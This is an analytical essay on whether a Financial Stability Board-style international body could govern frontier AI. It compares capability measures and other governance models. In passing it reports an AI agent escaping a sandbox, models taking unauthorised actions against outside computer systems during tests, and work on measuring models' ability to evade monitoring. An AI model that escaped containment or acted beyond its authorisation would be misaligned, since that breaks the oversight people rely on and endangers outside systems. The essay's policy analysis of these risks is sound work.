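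FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, had a resolution plan ready for Credit Suisse. It had worked on the plan for months with British and American authorities and had valued the bank twice. According to the FSB's *2023 Bank Failures* (2023), the plan would have wiped out the shareholders and converted all of the bank's bail-in bonds into shares. The bank would have reopened on Monday with common equity of around 44% of its risk-weighted assets, a very large cushion against losses.

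The Swiss government instead arranged a sale to UBS, the country's largest bank, and used an emergency decree to stop the shareholders of both banks from voting on it. The government guaranteed up to 9 billion francs of losses after UBS had borne the first 5 billion, and the Swiss central bank offered up to 200 billion in new loans, half of them guaranteed by the government. Credit Suisse's shareholders received UBS shares worth 3 billion francs, while investors in a special class of its bonds, with a face value of about 16 billion, received nothing. In a resolution, shareholders would have lost everything before those bondholders lost anything. Taxpayers lost nothing, since Credit Suisse had repaid the government-backed loans by the end of May and UBS gave up the loss guarantee in August. But for some months they carried a risk that Carney had said the new standard would remove.

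The FSB concluded that the episode showed "the soundness of the international resolution framework", because the Swiss had a workable alternative to the merger. That conclusion has some merit, because governments had nothing comparable in 2008. This time, foreign authorities had confirmed that they would support the plan, the money to absorb the losses was available, and FINMA said it would have used the plan if the merger talks had failed.

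Still, having a plan that nobody used is weak evidence that the plan works. Karin Keller-Sutter, the Swiss finance minister, said she was not willing to make Switzerland the first country to experiment with closing a global bank, as BusinessLIVE reported in *Switzerland was right to back Credit Suisse rescue plan report notes* (2023). A finance minister facing the next failure would also be the first, so the same reason would apply, which is Hellwig's point about politics. His concern about funding was also borne out, because the government had to create its public backstop by emergency legislation.

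Converting the bail-in bonds into shares also raised legal doubts. American investors held a significant part of the bonds, and the conversion would have counted as a sale under US securities law. The bank would have had to register the new shares or rely on an exemption, which the US regulator does not confirm in advance. FINMA believed it had a solution, but the US regulator's staff thought a bank would struggle to prepare the necessary disclosures over a weekend.

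Other critics thought the Swiss had been too cautious. The FSB's review team interviewed representatives of 13 large global investors, who said the market had mostly expected a resolution and saw Credit Suisse's problems as specific to the bank. Most of the people interviewed by a Swiss expert group also thought the danger of a global financial crisis was much smaller than the Swiss authorities did. If they were right, the rules would have worked, but the Swiss government declined to use them. The FSB has no remedy for that, because nothing in its charter allows it to make a member go through with a resolution.

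The American failures that spring suggested that a bank too small for the list could still frighten customers of similar banks. Silicon Valley Bank, which had about $209 billion in assets, was not on the list and had only recently become subject to American rules on planning for failure. Depositors withdrew more than $40 billion in one day. US authorities resolved the bank without rescuing its shareholders, but they invoked an exception for systemic risk to stop the panic from spreading to uninsured depositors at other banks.

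In December 2023 the FSB (2023) said it would examine whether countries' public backstops were adequate for a range of bank failures. It published its peer review of those backstops in October 2026, three and a half years after the Credit Suisse rescue.

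## Does the financial model fit AI?

The financial model only partly fits AI. Harm from AI can spread across borders as bank failures do, and a few companies build the most capable models. But the FSB had national supervisors to coordinate, and they had a shared number to regulate, the capital ratio. AI has few such supervisors and no agreed number, although OpenAI and Anthropic argued publicly in late November and early December 2026 about what it might be.

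The FSB's way of working depends on seven conditions, which held at least roughly for banks after 2008:

- Harm spreads across borders.
- A few large firms matter most.
- National regulators already have legal powers and mainly need coordination.
- States gain from taking part, through market access and trust.
- A shared crisis has made the cost of inaction plain.
- Rival states do not treat the industry as a military asset.
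- Regulators agree on a quantity to regulate.

The list is inferred from the FSB's history. Carney has not published such a list, and Canadian officials have not publicly defended the comparison point by point, so any reply on their behalf is reconstructed.

### The FSB's own work on AI

The FSB already works on AI, but only to protect the financial system. A technology stability board would have the much wider job of protecting everyone from dangerous AI. The two jobs are easy to confuse because they overlap when someone uses an AI model to hack a bank.

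Bailey's August letter to the G20 was mostly about the FSB's own job. According to the FSB (2026), he considered cyber attacks the most immediate concern, but he also warned that investors were borrowing more to buy shares and that optimism about AI had helped push up prices. The FSB would have to deal with a crash in AI shares even if every model worked perfectly, but a model that helped someone make a pathogen would fall largely outside its mandate.

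He asked financial firms to prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms or shared technology dependencies" (Martin, 2026, *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*). Bank supervisors can require firms to do this. He also asked for models to be released safely worldwide, but neither bank supervisors nor the FSB can tell an AI developer when to release a model.

On 30 September Bailey called for a kill switch to shut AI systems down, according to *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation* (Popowicz, 2026). The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee was warning that AI was making risks to financial stability worse and more intertwined. In his October letter, Bailey returned to the FSB's own agenda. The risks he highlighted included AI, volatile government bonds and private credit (lending by firms other than banks), according to *FSB Chair Sets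 Out Work on AI & Stablecoins* (Basar, 2026).

Bailey has therefore identified a task that his own institution can't perform, which helps Carney's case for a separate body. But he isn't reported to have backed a technology stability board, and he may have been asking existing governments to do more.

### Harm across borders

In 2008 losses moved between countries through contracts. A loan from a German bank to an American one appeared in both banks' accounts, so supervisors could trace it if they looked. Harm from AI is more likely to spread through software that organisations everywhere use. Bailey, quoted by Vasques, argued that a country with weak defences or a poor capacity to recover could create trouble for others. A test in one country can also reach a computer in another. Martin noted that cybersecurity tests at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Britain's AI Security Institute had already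 led models to take unauthorised actions against outside computer systems.

This is the condition that AI meets best. Nobody has mapped which hospitals or power companies depend on which models, but a defender of Carney's comparison could point out that regulators also lacked a good map of the links between large banks before 2008 and began collecting the data afterwards. A technology stability board could also start by collecting data, which would require little authority.

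### A few large firms

The FSB can concentrate on 29 banks. Even fewer developers make the most capable AI models, so a board could bring them all into one meeting.

The group of AI developers is harder to contain, however. Smaller developers learn to match older frontier models at lower cost, and some companies publish their models for anyone to download and modify. A supervisor can restrict a bank for as long as it operates, but no authority can recall a downloaded model from every computer that holds it.

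The best reply is that dangerous abilities usually appear first in the most advanced models. A board that watched only the leading developers could warn other countries months before those abilities became common, giving them the time to prepare that Carney asked for in Dublin. They could use that time to make repairs, but the FSB's rules on large banks aim for lasting protection by requiring the banks to hold extra capital permanently.

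### Regulators with legal powers

The FSB hands its standards to agencies that can inspect a bank's books and order it to raise capital. Most countries have no agency with similar powers over AI, and even the AI security institutes depend on developers' cooperation.

METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives METR's main conclusions about risk but discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers. Bank supervisors also keep secrets, but they have a legal right to see a bank's books and can act on what they find, while METR had access by agreement and could only publish.

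A technology stability board would therefore begin with little to coordinate. It could still list the powers that a national AI authority needs, as the FSB did for authorities that deal with failing banks. Before 2008, few countries had laws that let them impose a failing bank's losses on its bondholders. In 2011 the FSB agreed which powers authorities should have, and many legislatures then passed laws granting them. But those countries were mostly adding powers to supervisors they already had, whereas many would have to create a supervisor for AI as well.

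### Gains from joining

A bank that wants to open a branch in New York or London needs permission from the local regulator, which will ask how well the bank's home country supervises it. Good supervision at home therefore helps a country's banks expand abroad. An AI developer can sell to foreign customers over the internet without opening an office there, and in most countries no official asks who supervises it.

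So far, the clearest reward for joining an AI board is access to the models, which OpenAI's Chris Lehane presented in June as one purpose of the forum his company wanted. Access is a strong reason to join for countries without leading developers, but a much weaker one for a country whose companies supply the models, since it already has access.

Members could try to create the missing incentive themselves. If several large markets admitted only models that had gone through agreed tests, developers would have a commercial reason to want their governments inside the system. But the governments of those markets would have to be willing to keep out a model their own companies wanted, possibly while competitors elsewhere were using it.

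### A shared crisis

Governments created the FSB after the worst financial crisis in decades. Its predecessor, the Forum, followed the Asian crisis of 1997 and 1998, but most G7 countries had escaped the worst of that crisis, and the Forum had little influence.

AI has had alarming incidents but nothing comparable to the 2008 financial crisis. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI paused work on its strongest models in September because an AI agent had broken out of a sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain it. The company said the pause came "at a real competitive cost". The incident mattered to specialists, but millions of people did not lose their jobs or savings because of it, and Trump still called fears of an AI takeover a hoax that month.

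The FSB's history suggests that governments may not act before a disaster, even though they should. A defender would say that the board's purpose is to act early. Breeden (2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, made a similar point about finance in June when she said officials must ensure that "the next technology surprise" does not become a test of financial stability.

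### Rivals and military power

States use sanctions and payment systems as weapons against each other, as Carney pointed out in June. But even hostile governments usually prefer their rivals' large banks to stay open, because a collapse would hurt them too.

Governments have less reason to want a rival's AI to succeed than its banks. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, wrote that countries have a growing stake in developing the most capable systems, and they credited AI with "strengthening our national security". A foreign army could learn far more from a report on how well a model breaks into computer networks than from a bank's capital ratio. Peer review works when members are willing to share their results, but governments would most want to keep results like these secret.

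If governments come to see frontier models mainly as weapons, they may still be able to cooperate, though the FSB would be a poor template. Rivals have agreed to limit weapons before, and they share an interest in keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and under human control. But arms agreements often include inspections and other verification because the parties do not trust one another, and the FSB has no inspectors.

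### The capital ratio

The remaining condition is an agreed quantity to regulate. A bank's capital ratio is its shareholders' money divided by its risk-weighted assets:

$120 billion ÷ $1 trillion = 12%

If the bank is in the bucket with a 2% surcharge, it needs at least 9%, which is the basic minimum of 4.5% plus the conservation buffer of 2.5% and the surcharge. It would then have three percentage points, or $30 billion, to spare.

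Supervisors in different countries calculate the ratio in roughly the same way, from audited accounts. It also measures how much a bank can lose before its lenders and depositors lose money, which supervisors care about directly. Even so, large banks estimate some of the risk weights themselves, and Credit Suisse was above its legal requirement when it failed. So AI needs a useful number, but it would be unfair to expect that number to be perfect.

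The three main candidate measures for AI are training compute, benchmark scores and perplexity, all meant to show how capable a model is. The closest equivalent in banking is the systemic score, which supervisors use to identify the banks that could do the most damage. They use the capital ratio to judge whether those banks are protected against loss. A board for AI would need both kinds of measure to determine when a model has become powerful enough to need stronger safeguards and whether the safeguards are adequate. The public debate has so far been mostly about measures of capability.

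Any number would also need frequent revision. Breeden said the length of software tasks that the latest models could complete was doubling about every seven months in 2019 and every four months in 2024. The FSB's standard on loss-absorbing capacity took a little over seven years from consultation to full effect. At the 2024 pace, task length would double more than 20 times in that period.

### Training compute

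Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Regulators find it attractive because developers can count it and very large training runs need data centres that are hard to hide. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, uses a threshold of 10^26 operations.

On 4 December Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations in training. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese report on his statement, adds that these included some models that advanced the frontier and that he attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms. A rule based only on a threshold of 10^26 operations could therefore miss some of the strongest models in the world.

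Since June, Anthropic has proposed a threshold of 10^25, a tenth of the old one. It would cover more models, including more of Anthropic's own, but better algorithms would weaken it too. If they cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third every year, then in about two years developers could stay below the new threshold with models as strong as those at the old one.

backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, called the disclosure bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that McCandlish had spoken only of most models, so the very strongest may have used more. Both are right as far as they go. Large clusters still matter, but a threshold on a single training run is a weaker guide to danger than many people had assumed.

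Regulators could instead limit all the compute that a company spends on making its models more capable. They would then have to decide which uses count, because the same chips can train a new model, serve customers or run safety research. *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) proposed a classification designed to count too much rather than too little, so that companies could not escape a limit by renaming their work.

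### Benchmark scores

A benchmark is a standard set of tasks with a score, so it measures what a finished model can do, whatever method the developer used. A single benchmark stops distinguishing the best models once they get nearly everything right. The Epoch Capabilities Index tries to solve this by combining many benchmarks. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an explanation of the method, describes how the index uses a statistical technique called item response theory to place models and tests on one scale of difficulty. A model doesn't have to take every test, just as two students can take different exams and still receive comparable marks.

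The index still depends on having tests that are hard enough. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published by METR in November, reported that the abilities most relevant to AI research were "getting harder to measure". An index score of 150 also does not correspond to any particular amount of harm, whereas a capital ratio of 12% means that a bank can lose 12% of its risk-weighted assets before its shareholders' money is gone.

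### Perplexity

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested a different measure on 22 November. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argued that developers should compare their models by perplexity and use it to inform shared safety standards. Altman and Brockman backed the idea on 30 November, calling perplexity the "closest approximation of model IQ".

Developers first train a language model to predict text, a stage known as pretraining. The model reads some text and gives a probability to every token, meaning a word or part of a word, that could come next. Perplexity shows how much probability it gave to the tokens that actually came next. For n tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the formula is:

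perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

If the next three tokens are "the cat sat" and a model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the product is 1/64 and its cube root is 1/4. The perplexity is the inverse of that, 4, which means that on average the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A better model that gave probabilities of 1/2, 1/2 and 1/4 would have a perplexity of about 2.5, and a perfect model would have a perplexity of 1.

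Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, which they call loss. The two models in the example would have losses of about 1.39 and 0.92. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI gave losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and said that a model at about 0.76 had started to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70.

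Pachocki proposed that developers agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and cross each one only after their ability to understand and monitor AI has reached a certain milestone. Lorica (2026) pointed out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that loss has an advantage over benchmarks here because it has remained informative while many of them became obsolete.

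However, the figures are hard to compare between companies. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) explains that they depend on the test data and on how a model divides text into tokens. In the example above, a model that split the same text into six tokens and gave the whole passage the same probability of 1/64 would have a perplexity of 2 instead of 4 without predicting any better. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, thought a third party could fairly easily solve the data problem by creating a shared test set. The Basel Committee did something similar when it set common definitions of capital and risk weights for banks.

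### Kaplan's reply

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and welcomed shared measures, but argued that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

First, it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for solving problems, writing code or behaving as they want. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives the figures that Kaplan used for OpenAI's models. The scores come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index.

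| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet show the same pattern, with nearly identical losses but scores of 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concluded that loss gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound". A model with a very low loss is almost certainly powerful, but one with a higher loss may be powerful too, and overlooking such a model is the mistake a safety regulator would most want to avoid. The scale belongs to a rival company, but Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* also found that progress on the index accelerated in 2024, roughly when developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement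 learning.

Kaplan's second objection was that a company could easily make its model's loss look worse without making the model less capable. Larsen and colleagues gave the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It would assign zero probability to any Z in the text, so its perplexity would be infinite, though it could still be very useful. A company could also raise the loss more subtly. Assuming that OpenAI's figures are natural logarithms per token, it could train the model with a loss of 0.76 to give one-in-a-million odds to the correct token in 1% of cases. The loss would rise to about 0.89, close to GPT-4's. Banks also have an incentive to flatter their ratios, and auditors and supervisors exist partly to catch those that do. Larsen and colleagues wanted technical auditors to read training code and data for the same reason.

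His third concern was that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thought more likely to produce models that depart from what people intend. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports that Anthropic has thousands of training environments for this stage and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. A close parallel in finance is the shift of lending from banks to less regulated firms.

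A perplexity limit could still be useful. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated that, among downloadable models with the same perplexity, capability rose about half as fast as it did at the frontier of downloadable models. If that also held for the leading companies, which Ivanov considered far from certain, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress. Larsen and colleagues supported the proposal despite its faults. Their larger worry was that companies would keep finding better training methods under the cap, and could then advance very quickly if someone lifted or broke it.

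Kaplan wanted to track three other things alongside loss: the capability of the finished model, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The monitoring test is the closest anyone in this exchange came to a capital ratio, because it measures whether a safeguard would work, but it is also the least developed of the three. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed measuring how well people oversee the company's AI agents, but no group of governments has agreed what level of oversight would be enough.

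A defender of Carney's proposal could reasonably argue that international bodies exist to settle such questions. Banks had no common capital ratio until the Basel Committee agreed one in 1988. In OpenAI's proposal, Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. A technology stability board could set the limit and check compliance, though no Canadian official has publicly suggested that it should. Like the FSB, it would have to rely on national governments to punish companies, because only they have the power to do so.

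## Who had proposed such a body before, and what other models exist?

Robert Fay, a researcher at a Canadian think tank, proposed a digital counterpart to the Financial Stability Board (FSB) in 2019. Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman proposed one for AI in 2023. Other researchers have looked for models outside finance, in nuclear inspection, civil aviation and the UN's climate panel. These models differ most when a developer's home government refuses to cooperate.

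### The Digital Stability Board

Fay worked at the Centre for International Governance Innovation in Waterloo, Ontario. He first set out the idea in an essay for the centre's collection *Models for Platform Governance*, by Owen, Docquir and colleagues. He and Rohinton Medhora, then the centre's president, turned it into a proposal to the G20 in *A Global Governance Framework for Digital Technologies* (2021).

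They compared the large social media platforms with the banks of the 1990s and 2000s, which had grown enormous under light regulation because officials trusted self-interest and reputation to restrain them. The Financial Stability Forum was a "talk shop" whose recommendations no country had to follow. The platforms had likewise become "systemic operators with little oversight". Most people also lived outside the three main systems of digital rules (American, European and Chinese), and many of their governments had to follow one of these systems with little say in its rules. Carney made a similar complaint in June 2026 about Canada's dependence on foreign suppliers.

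The Digital Stability Board would have had five functions:

1. Coordinate standards and policies for data and AI, on subjects from privacy and competition to disinformation and elections.
2. Monitor whether countries put the standards into practice, and review the platforms' own compliance.
3. Assess risks in the digital economy, using the platforms' data and algorithms.
4. Try out new rules in regulatory sandboxes, which are small trials under a regulator's supervision.
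5. Pass on good practice to other organisations and to countries with few experts of their own.

A plenary would meet at least once a year to set objectives, and the board would report to the G20. Regulators, standard-setting bodies, civil society groups and the platforms would take part in its working groups. In *Global tech could be regulated like global banks*, Fay wanted the process open to every country and organisation that wished to join.

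Fay and Medhora credited the FSB's success partly to forums that include civil society. This overstates how open the FSB is, since its charter gives seats only to public authorities. A board that worked alongside the companies it reviewed would have been a new kind of institution, so the FSB's record is weaker evidence that such a board would succeed. Fay and Medhora expected the platforms to resist giving access to their algorithms, but argued that regulators of banks and medicines already have comparable access. Those regulators are mostly national agencies with legal powers, however, and the FSB has never had such access.

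Carney doesn't explain why governments couldn't extend the bodies they already have instead of creating a new one. Fay and Medhora argued that the IMF and the World Bank were too busy, that no existing body covered the whole range of digital problems, and that dividing the work among several would leave it piecemeal. Their argument was stronger in 2021 than it is now, because several countries have since created AI security institutes that a new body could connect. Their proposal also came out more than a year before ChatGPT, and none of its five functions covers testing a model before release.

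A group of companies including Mastercard, SoftBank and IBM asked the G7 for a weaker body, Venkataramakrishnan reported in the Financial Times. Their Data and Technology Forum, also modelled on the FSB, would have recommended ways to coordinate policy on AI and cyber security without proposing firm regulations. Michael Froman, then Mastercard's vice-chair, said such a forum was urgently needed "to prevent fragmentation". Conflicting national rules are expensive for companies that operate in many countries, so they can support an FSB-like body for reasons that have little to do with safety.

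### The Geotechnology Stability Board

Bremmer is a political scientist who founded the consultancy Eurasia Group. Suleyman co-founded the AI company DeepMind and was running another, Inflection AI, when they wrote *The AI Power Paradox* for the magazine *Foreign Affairs*. In that essay, Bremmer and Suleyman (2023) called their approach "technoprudentialism", after macroprudential policy, which protects the financial system as a whole instead of individual banks. Eurasia Group defines the term as identifying and reducing systemic risks from new technologies before they occur, without stifling innovation.

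They wanted at least three institutions. The first, a scientific body, would establish the facts about AI. Under the second, modelled on arms control, the United States and China would accept monitoring of advanced chips and data centres. The third, the Geotechnology Stability Board, would pool expertise to prevent or respond to AI emergencies, with support from national regulators and standard-setting bodies. It would deal directly with the largest technology companies and stop companies from escaping rules by moving to a more lenient country.

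Its most unusual power concerned open models, which anyone can download. If somebody uploaded an extremely dangerous one, the board would have "the clear authority—and ability—to take it down", or could direct national authorities to do so. The FSB has no such power over banks. Taking a model down would be of little use once people had downloaded copies.

Bremmer and Suleyman wanted companies to sign international agreements on AI, since governments "neither understand nor control" the technology. Suleyman had an interest in this as the head of an AI company, although he and Bremmer also warned against letting companies capture their regulators and said states should keep a final veto over policy. That veto could weaken the board's takedown power, because the government of the country hosting a dangerous model might be able to overrule the board.

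A second difficulty is their demand that AI governance be "impermeable". They argued that a single dangerous model could cause untold damage, so the whole system would be only as safe as its worst-governed country or company. The FSB, however, tolerates uneven adoption. Banking can survive one country adopting a capital rule late, because banks elsewhere are still stronger than before. If AI safety depends on the weakest member, soft law is a poor way to achieve it. That premise may be too strong, though, since stricter rules for most leading developers would still reduce the number of dangerous models.

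The essay treats licensing and safety testing as mechanisms that governments would need in addition to the three institutions. So the technology stability board's closest predecessor was not explicitly assigned pre-release evaluation, the one concrete task Canadian officials have given the board.

### Whether Carney drew on them

No published report appears to link Carney's remark to either proposal. He named only the FSB in the interview, and as its former chair he could easily have thought of the comparison himself.

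Carney's AI minister, Evan Solomon, however, knew of the Geotechnology Stability Board. In 2023 he took part in a special report by GZERO Media, which Bremmer founded, where Bremmer and Suleyman discussed their plan. Solomon had been GZERO Media's publisher since 2022 and left to run for Carney's Liberals, according to its article *Evan Solomon to run for Liberals*. This connection may explain the similar name, but it is not evidence that Solomon brought the idea to Carney. Fay's connection is weaker. He held several senior posts at the Bank of Canada, which Carney once ran.

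The G7 lunch in June 2026 is a more immediate possible influence. The leaders heard Altman's proposal for a forum and another from Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for a US-led alliance to set rules for AI. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* that Canada favoured the alliance but that the lunch produced no binding outcome. A US-led alliance would be easier to assemble than a board open to everyone, but it would leave out China.

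### Functions before institutions

An international body for AI could do several jobs, and the FSB is a model for only some of them. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho et al., 2023) describes four possible institutions. A commission would build scientific consensus about the risks and benefits. A governance organisation would set standards, help countries apply them and perhaps monitor compliance. A partnership between governments and companies would give poorer countries access to advanced AI. A joint research project would bring leading scientists together to work on safety.

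A board like the FSB would mostly do the work of the governance organisation. It could also collect evidence about risks, but its members would be officials with national interests, so it would be less suitable as a neutral scientific authority. Neither Carney nor Solomon has publicly said that the board would run a research programme or help distribute AI to poorer countries.

### Nuclear inspection

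The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can send inspectors into a country. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material and let the agency check it. Inspectors compare the state's accounts with what they find, take samples, and install cameras and seals. The agency defines a "significant quantity" of plutonium as 8 kilograms, roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a bomb. If the agency's governing board finds that a state has broken its safeguards commitments, the board reports the state to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions.

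Advanced chips are the closest thing in AI to plutonium. Inspectors could count chips, visit data centres and check whether a developer had declared its large training runs. The comparison weakens once training is over, because the finished model is a file that someone can copy or steal. Inspectors also couldn't tell from the computing power used in training whether a model can break into a hospital's network, so they would have to test the model as well.

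Bremmer and Suleyman rejected nuclear arms control as a general template, arguing that AI was far easier to copy than a weapon and that private companies controlled it, but they borrowed its methods for chips and data centres. In *Building Blocks for AI Governance* (2023), they added that verification would be even harder for AI than it had been for nuclear arms. This is a good objection to a system that tries to control every model, but a weaker one to a system that monitors only the largest training runs, which still need many chips in one or a few places.

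The treaty also treats countries unequally. It requires inspections only of states without nuclear weapons. The five states it recognises as nuclear powers, including the United States and China, undergo only the inspections they volunteer for. An AI treaty that exempted those two countries would miss most of the leading developers.

A determined state can leave the treaty even if it is bound by the rules. North Korea expelled the inspectors at the end of 2002, announced its withdrawal in January 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Other governments could at least tell from the expulsion that something was wrong.

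### Certification and market access

Civil aviation relies on national regulators. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, sets minimum standards and audits how well each country supervises its airlines. National authorities license airlines and aircraft, and other countries accept those licences if the standards are met. A country with poor supervision can lose business abroad. The US regulator, which does its own assessments, downgraded Mexico in May 2021. Until September 2023, Mexican airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but not add new ones.

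Trager and colleagues (2023) adapted this system in *International Governance of Civilian AI*. They proposed an international AI organisation that would certify countries instead of companies or models. A country would qualify if its laws met agreed minimum standards and its regulator enforced them. Member states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains involved AI from uncertified countries, and could also stop selling those countries specialised chips.

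The trade rules would give countries a commercial reason to join, which an FSB for AI would otherwise lack. Certification also means sharing fewer secrets abroad, since international auditors would mainly examine the regulator's work and would not need a copy of each new model. That could make the system more acceptable to governments that regard their models as military assets.

It has three practical problems. Most countries have no AI regulator to certify. Customs officers could not easily tell whether a car's designers had used an uncertified model, and a downloaded model never passes through customs. A ban would hurt the countries imposing it if they depended on the supplier. Mexico needed access to the American market more than the United States needed extra Mexican flights, but Canada would be in a much weaker position if it tried to keep out the leading American models.

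### Scientific assessment

Governments set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change through two UN bodies in 1988. Its scientists review existing research and report on the causes of climate change, its likely effects and the options for dealing with it. They do not tell governments which policies to adopt. Government delegates approve the summary for policymakers line by line, which slows the work but makes it harder for a government to reject the findings later.

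Bremmer and Suleyman wanted a scientific panel on AI because countries cannot agree on rules if they disagree about what the technology can do. The UN now has one. Membership requires little, so rival states can take part without opening their laboratories to outsiders.

Climate assessments come out every five to seven years, which is too slow for AI. An AI panel would need to publish at least once a year and issue warnings in between. It would still depend on published research or on what companies chose to disclose.

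### One dangerous model under each system

Suppose a company in Country A has finished a model that can break into well-defended computer networks without human help. The company discovered this in its own tests, told its government and plans to release the model in 30 days. Hospitals in Country B use the same software as the networks in the tests. Country B wants a delay, but Country A refuses because it expects a foreign rival to release a similar model within months.

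None of these systems exists yet for AI in this form, so the answers below are based on how each one works in its original field or on the proposal for it.

| Model | Who would learn of the danger before release | Who could act | What would happen after Country A's refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| FSB | Country A; other members if it told them | Country A's authorities | Peers could criticise Country A and prepare their own defences |
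| Digital Stability Board | The board, if the company gave it access | National authorities | The board could publish its concerns |
| Geotechnology Stability Board | The board, through its direct contact with the company | National authorities, and the board itself if the model were open | Country A could probably use its veto |
| Nuclear inspection | Inspectors would know of the training run, and of the danger only if they tested the model | The governing board and the UN Security Council | Sanctions, unless a permanent member of the Council vetoed them |
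| Aviation certification | Country A's regulator; auditors would know how good that regulator was | Country A's regulator, and importing countries | Country A could lose its certificate and its access to markets |
| Climate panel | Nobody on the panel, unless the company disclosed it | Nobody, through the panel | The danger would appear in a later report |

Under all six systems, the release could go ahead on day 30. The Security Council could in theory act in time, but the United States and China are permanent members, so either could veto action against itself. Revoking a certificate would probably require an audit and a vote, so the threat of losing it would have to influence Country A's government long before this model was finished.

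A warning would still be useful. If Country B heard on the first day, its hospitals would have almost a month to repair their software or disconnect their most exposed machines. The FSB model could deliver that warning if Country A was willing to share the test results, even if it refused to delay the release. A government might plausibly take that position if it worried more about losing a commercial race than about embarrassment. But the details would also help attackers, so only a few officials and software makers could be told.

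If the company released the model for download, other countries would have to act within those 30 days, because import bans and takedown orders would come too late for the copies already made. If it kept the model on its own servers, Country A could change its mind after an attack and order the company to switch the model off.

Two events in 2026 resemble parts of this case. The suspension of Anthropic's two models in June showed that a home state can cause problems for others by acting as well as by refusing to act. The FSB's August letter to the G20 was the kind of warning that an FSB-like board could spread. Martin reported that the FSB used the letter to call on technology providers as well as financial firms to prepare for severe disruption.

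A country's refusal to cooperate is the hardest problem for any of these systems, and banking regulation has not solved it either, as Switzerland showed with Credit Suisse. An FSB-like board would work much better if Country A were willing to cooperate but unsure what to do. Its members could agree in advance on which abilities should trigger a warning, whom to call and how much time to give software makers for repairs.

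### How quickly governments could build each one

On 3 December, Solomon told reporters that something needed to be set up very quickly because AI safety and cybersecurity were urgent (Karadeglija, 2026, *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*). The need for speed favours the FSB model, because G20 leaders created the FSB at a single summit without a treaty, although they had the older Forum to build on. By contrast, President Dwight Eisenhower proposed an international atomic agency in 1953, but the IAEA didn't open until 1957, and the treaty behind most of its inspections took effect only in 1970.

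A board that starts quickly could still fall behind the technology. A post on the Oxford Law Blogs accepts the parallel between AI and the 2008 crisis, since a handful of firms supply the chips, cloud services and models on which everyone else depends. But it argues that pace is the deeper problem, because rules written for stable markets become outdated when an industry keeps changing. This is a stronger argument against using the board mainly to write detailed standards than against using it to exchange warnings, which members could do within days.

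Governments could also begin with an FSB-like board and attach market access to its reviews later. Finance has a precedent in the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 created in 1989 to fight money laundering. It has no treaty and cannot fine anyone, but it publishes lists of countries with weak controls, and banks elsewhere then become more cautious about dealing with those countries. Trager and colleagues drew on it for their certification scheme. The task force has put two of its G20 members, Turkey and South Africa, on its list for closer monitoring, but it has never listed the United States.

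## Could an international board test AI models before release?

An international board could probably get AI models tested before release, because government institutes in several countries already do this and have formed a network to compare their methods. Pre-release testing is the one concrete task that Evan Solomon named for the board. Acting on the results would be much harder, because few authorities can stop a company from releasing a model that tests poorly.

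### From access to a decision

A full evaluation takes six steps. Testers get access to the model, choose which dangers to look for, draw out the model's full ability, compare the results with a capability threshold and report what they found. Someone then has to decide whether the model can be released.

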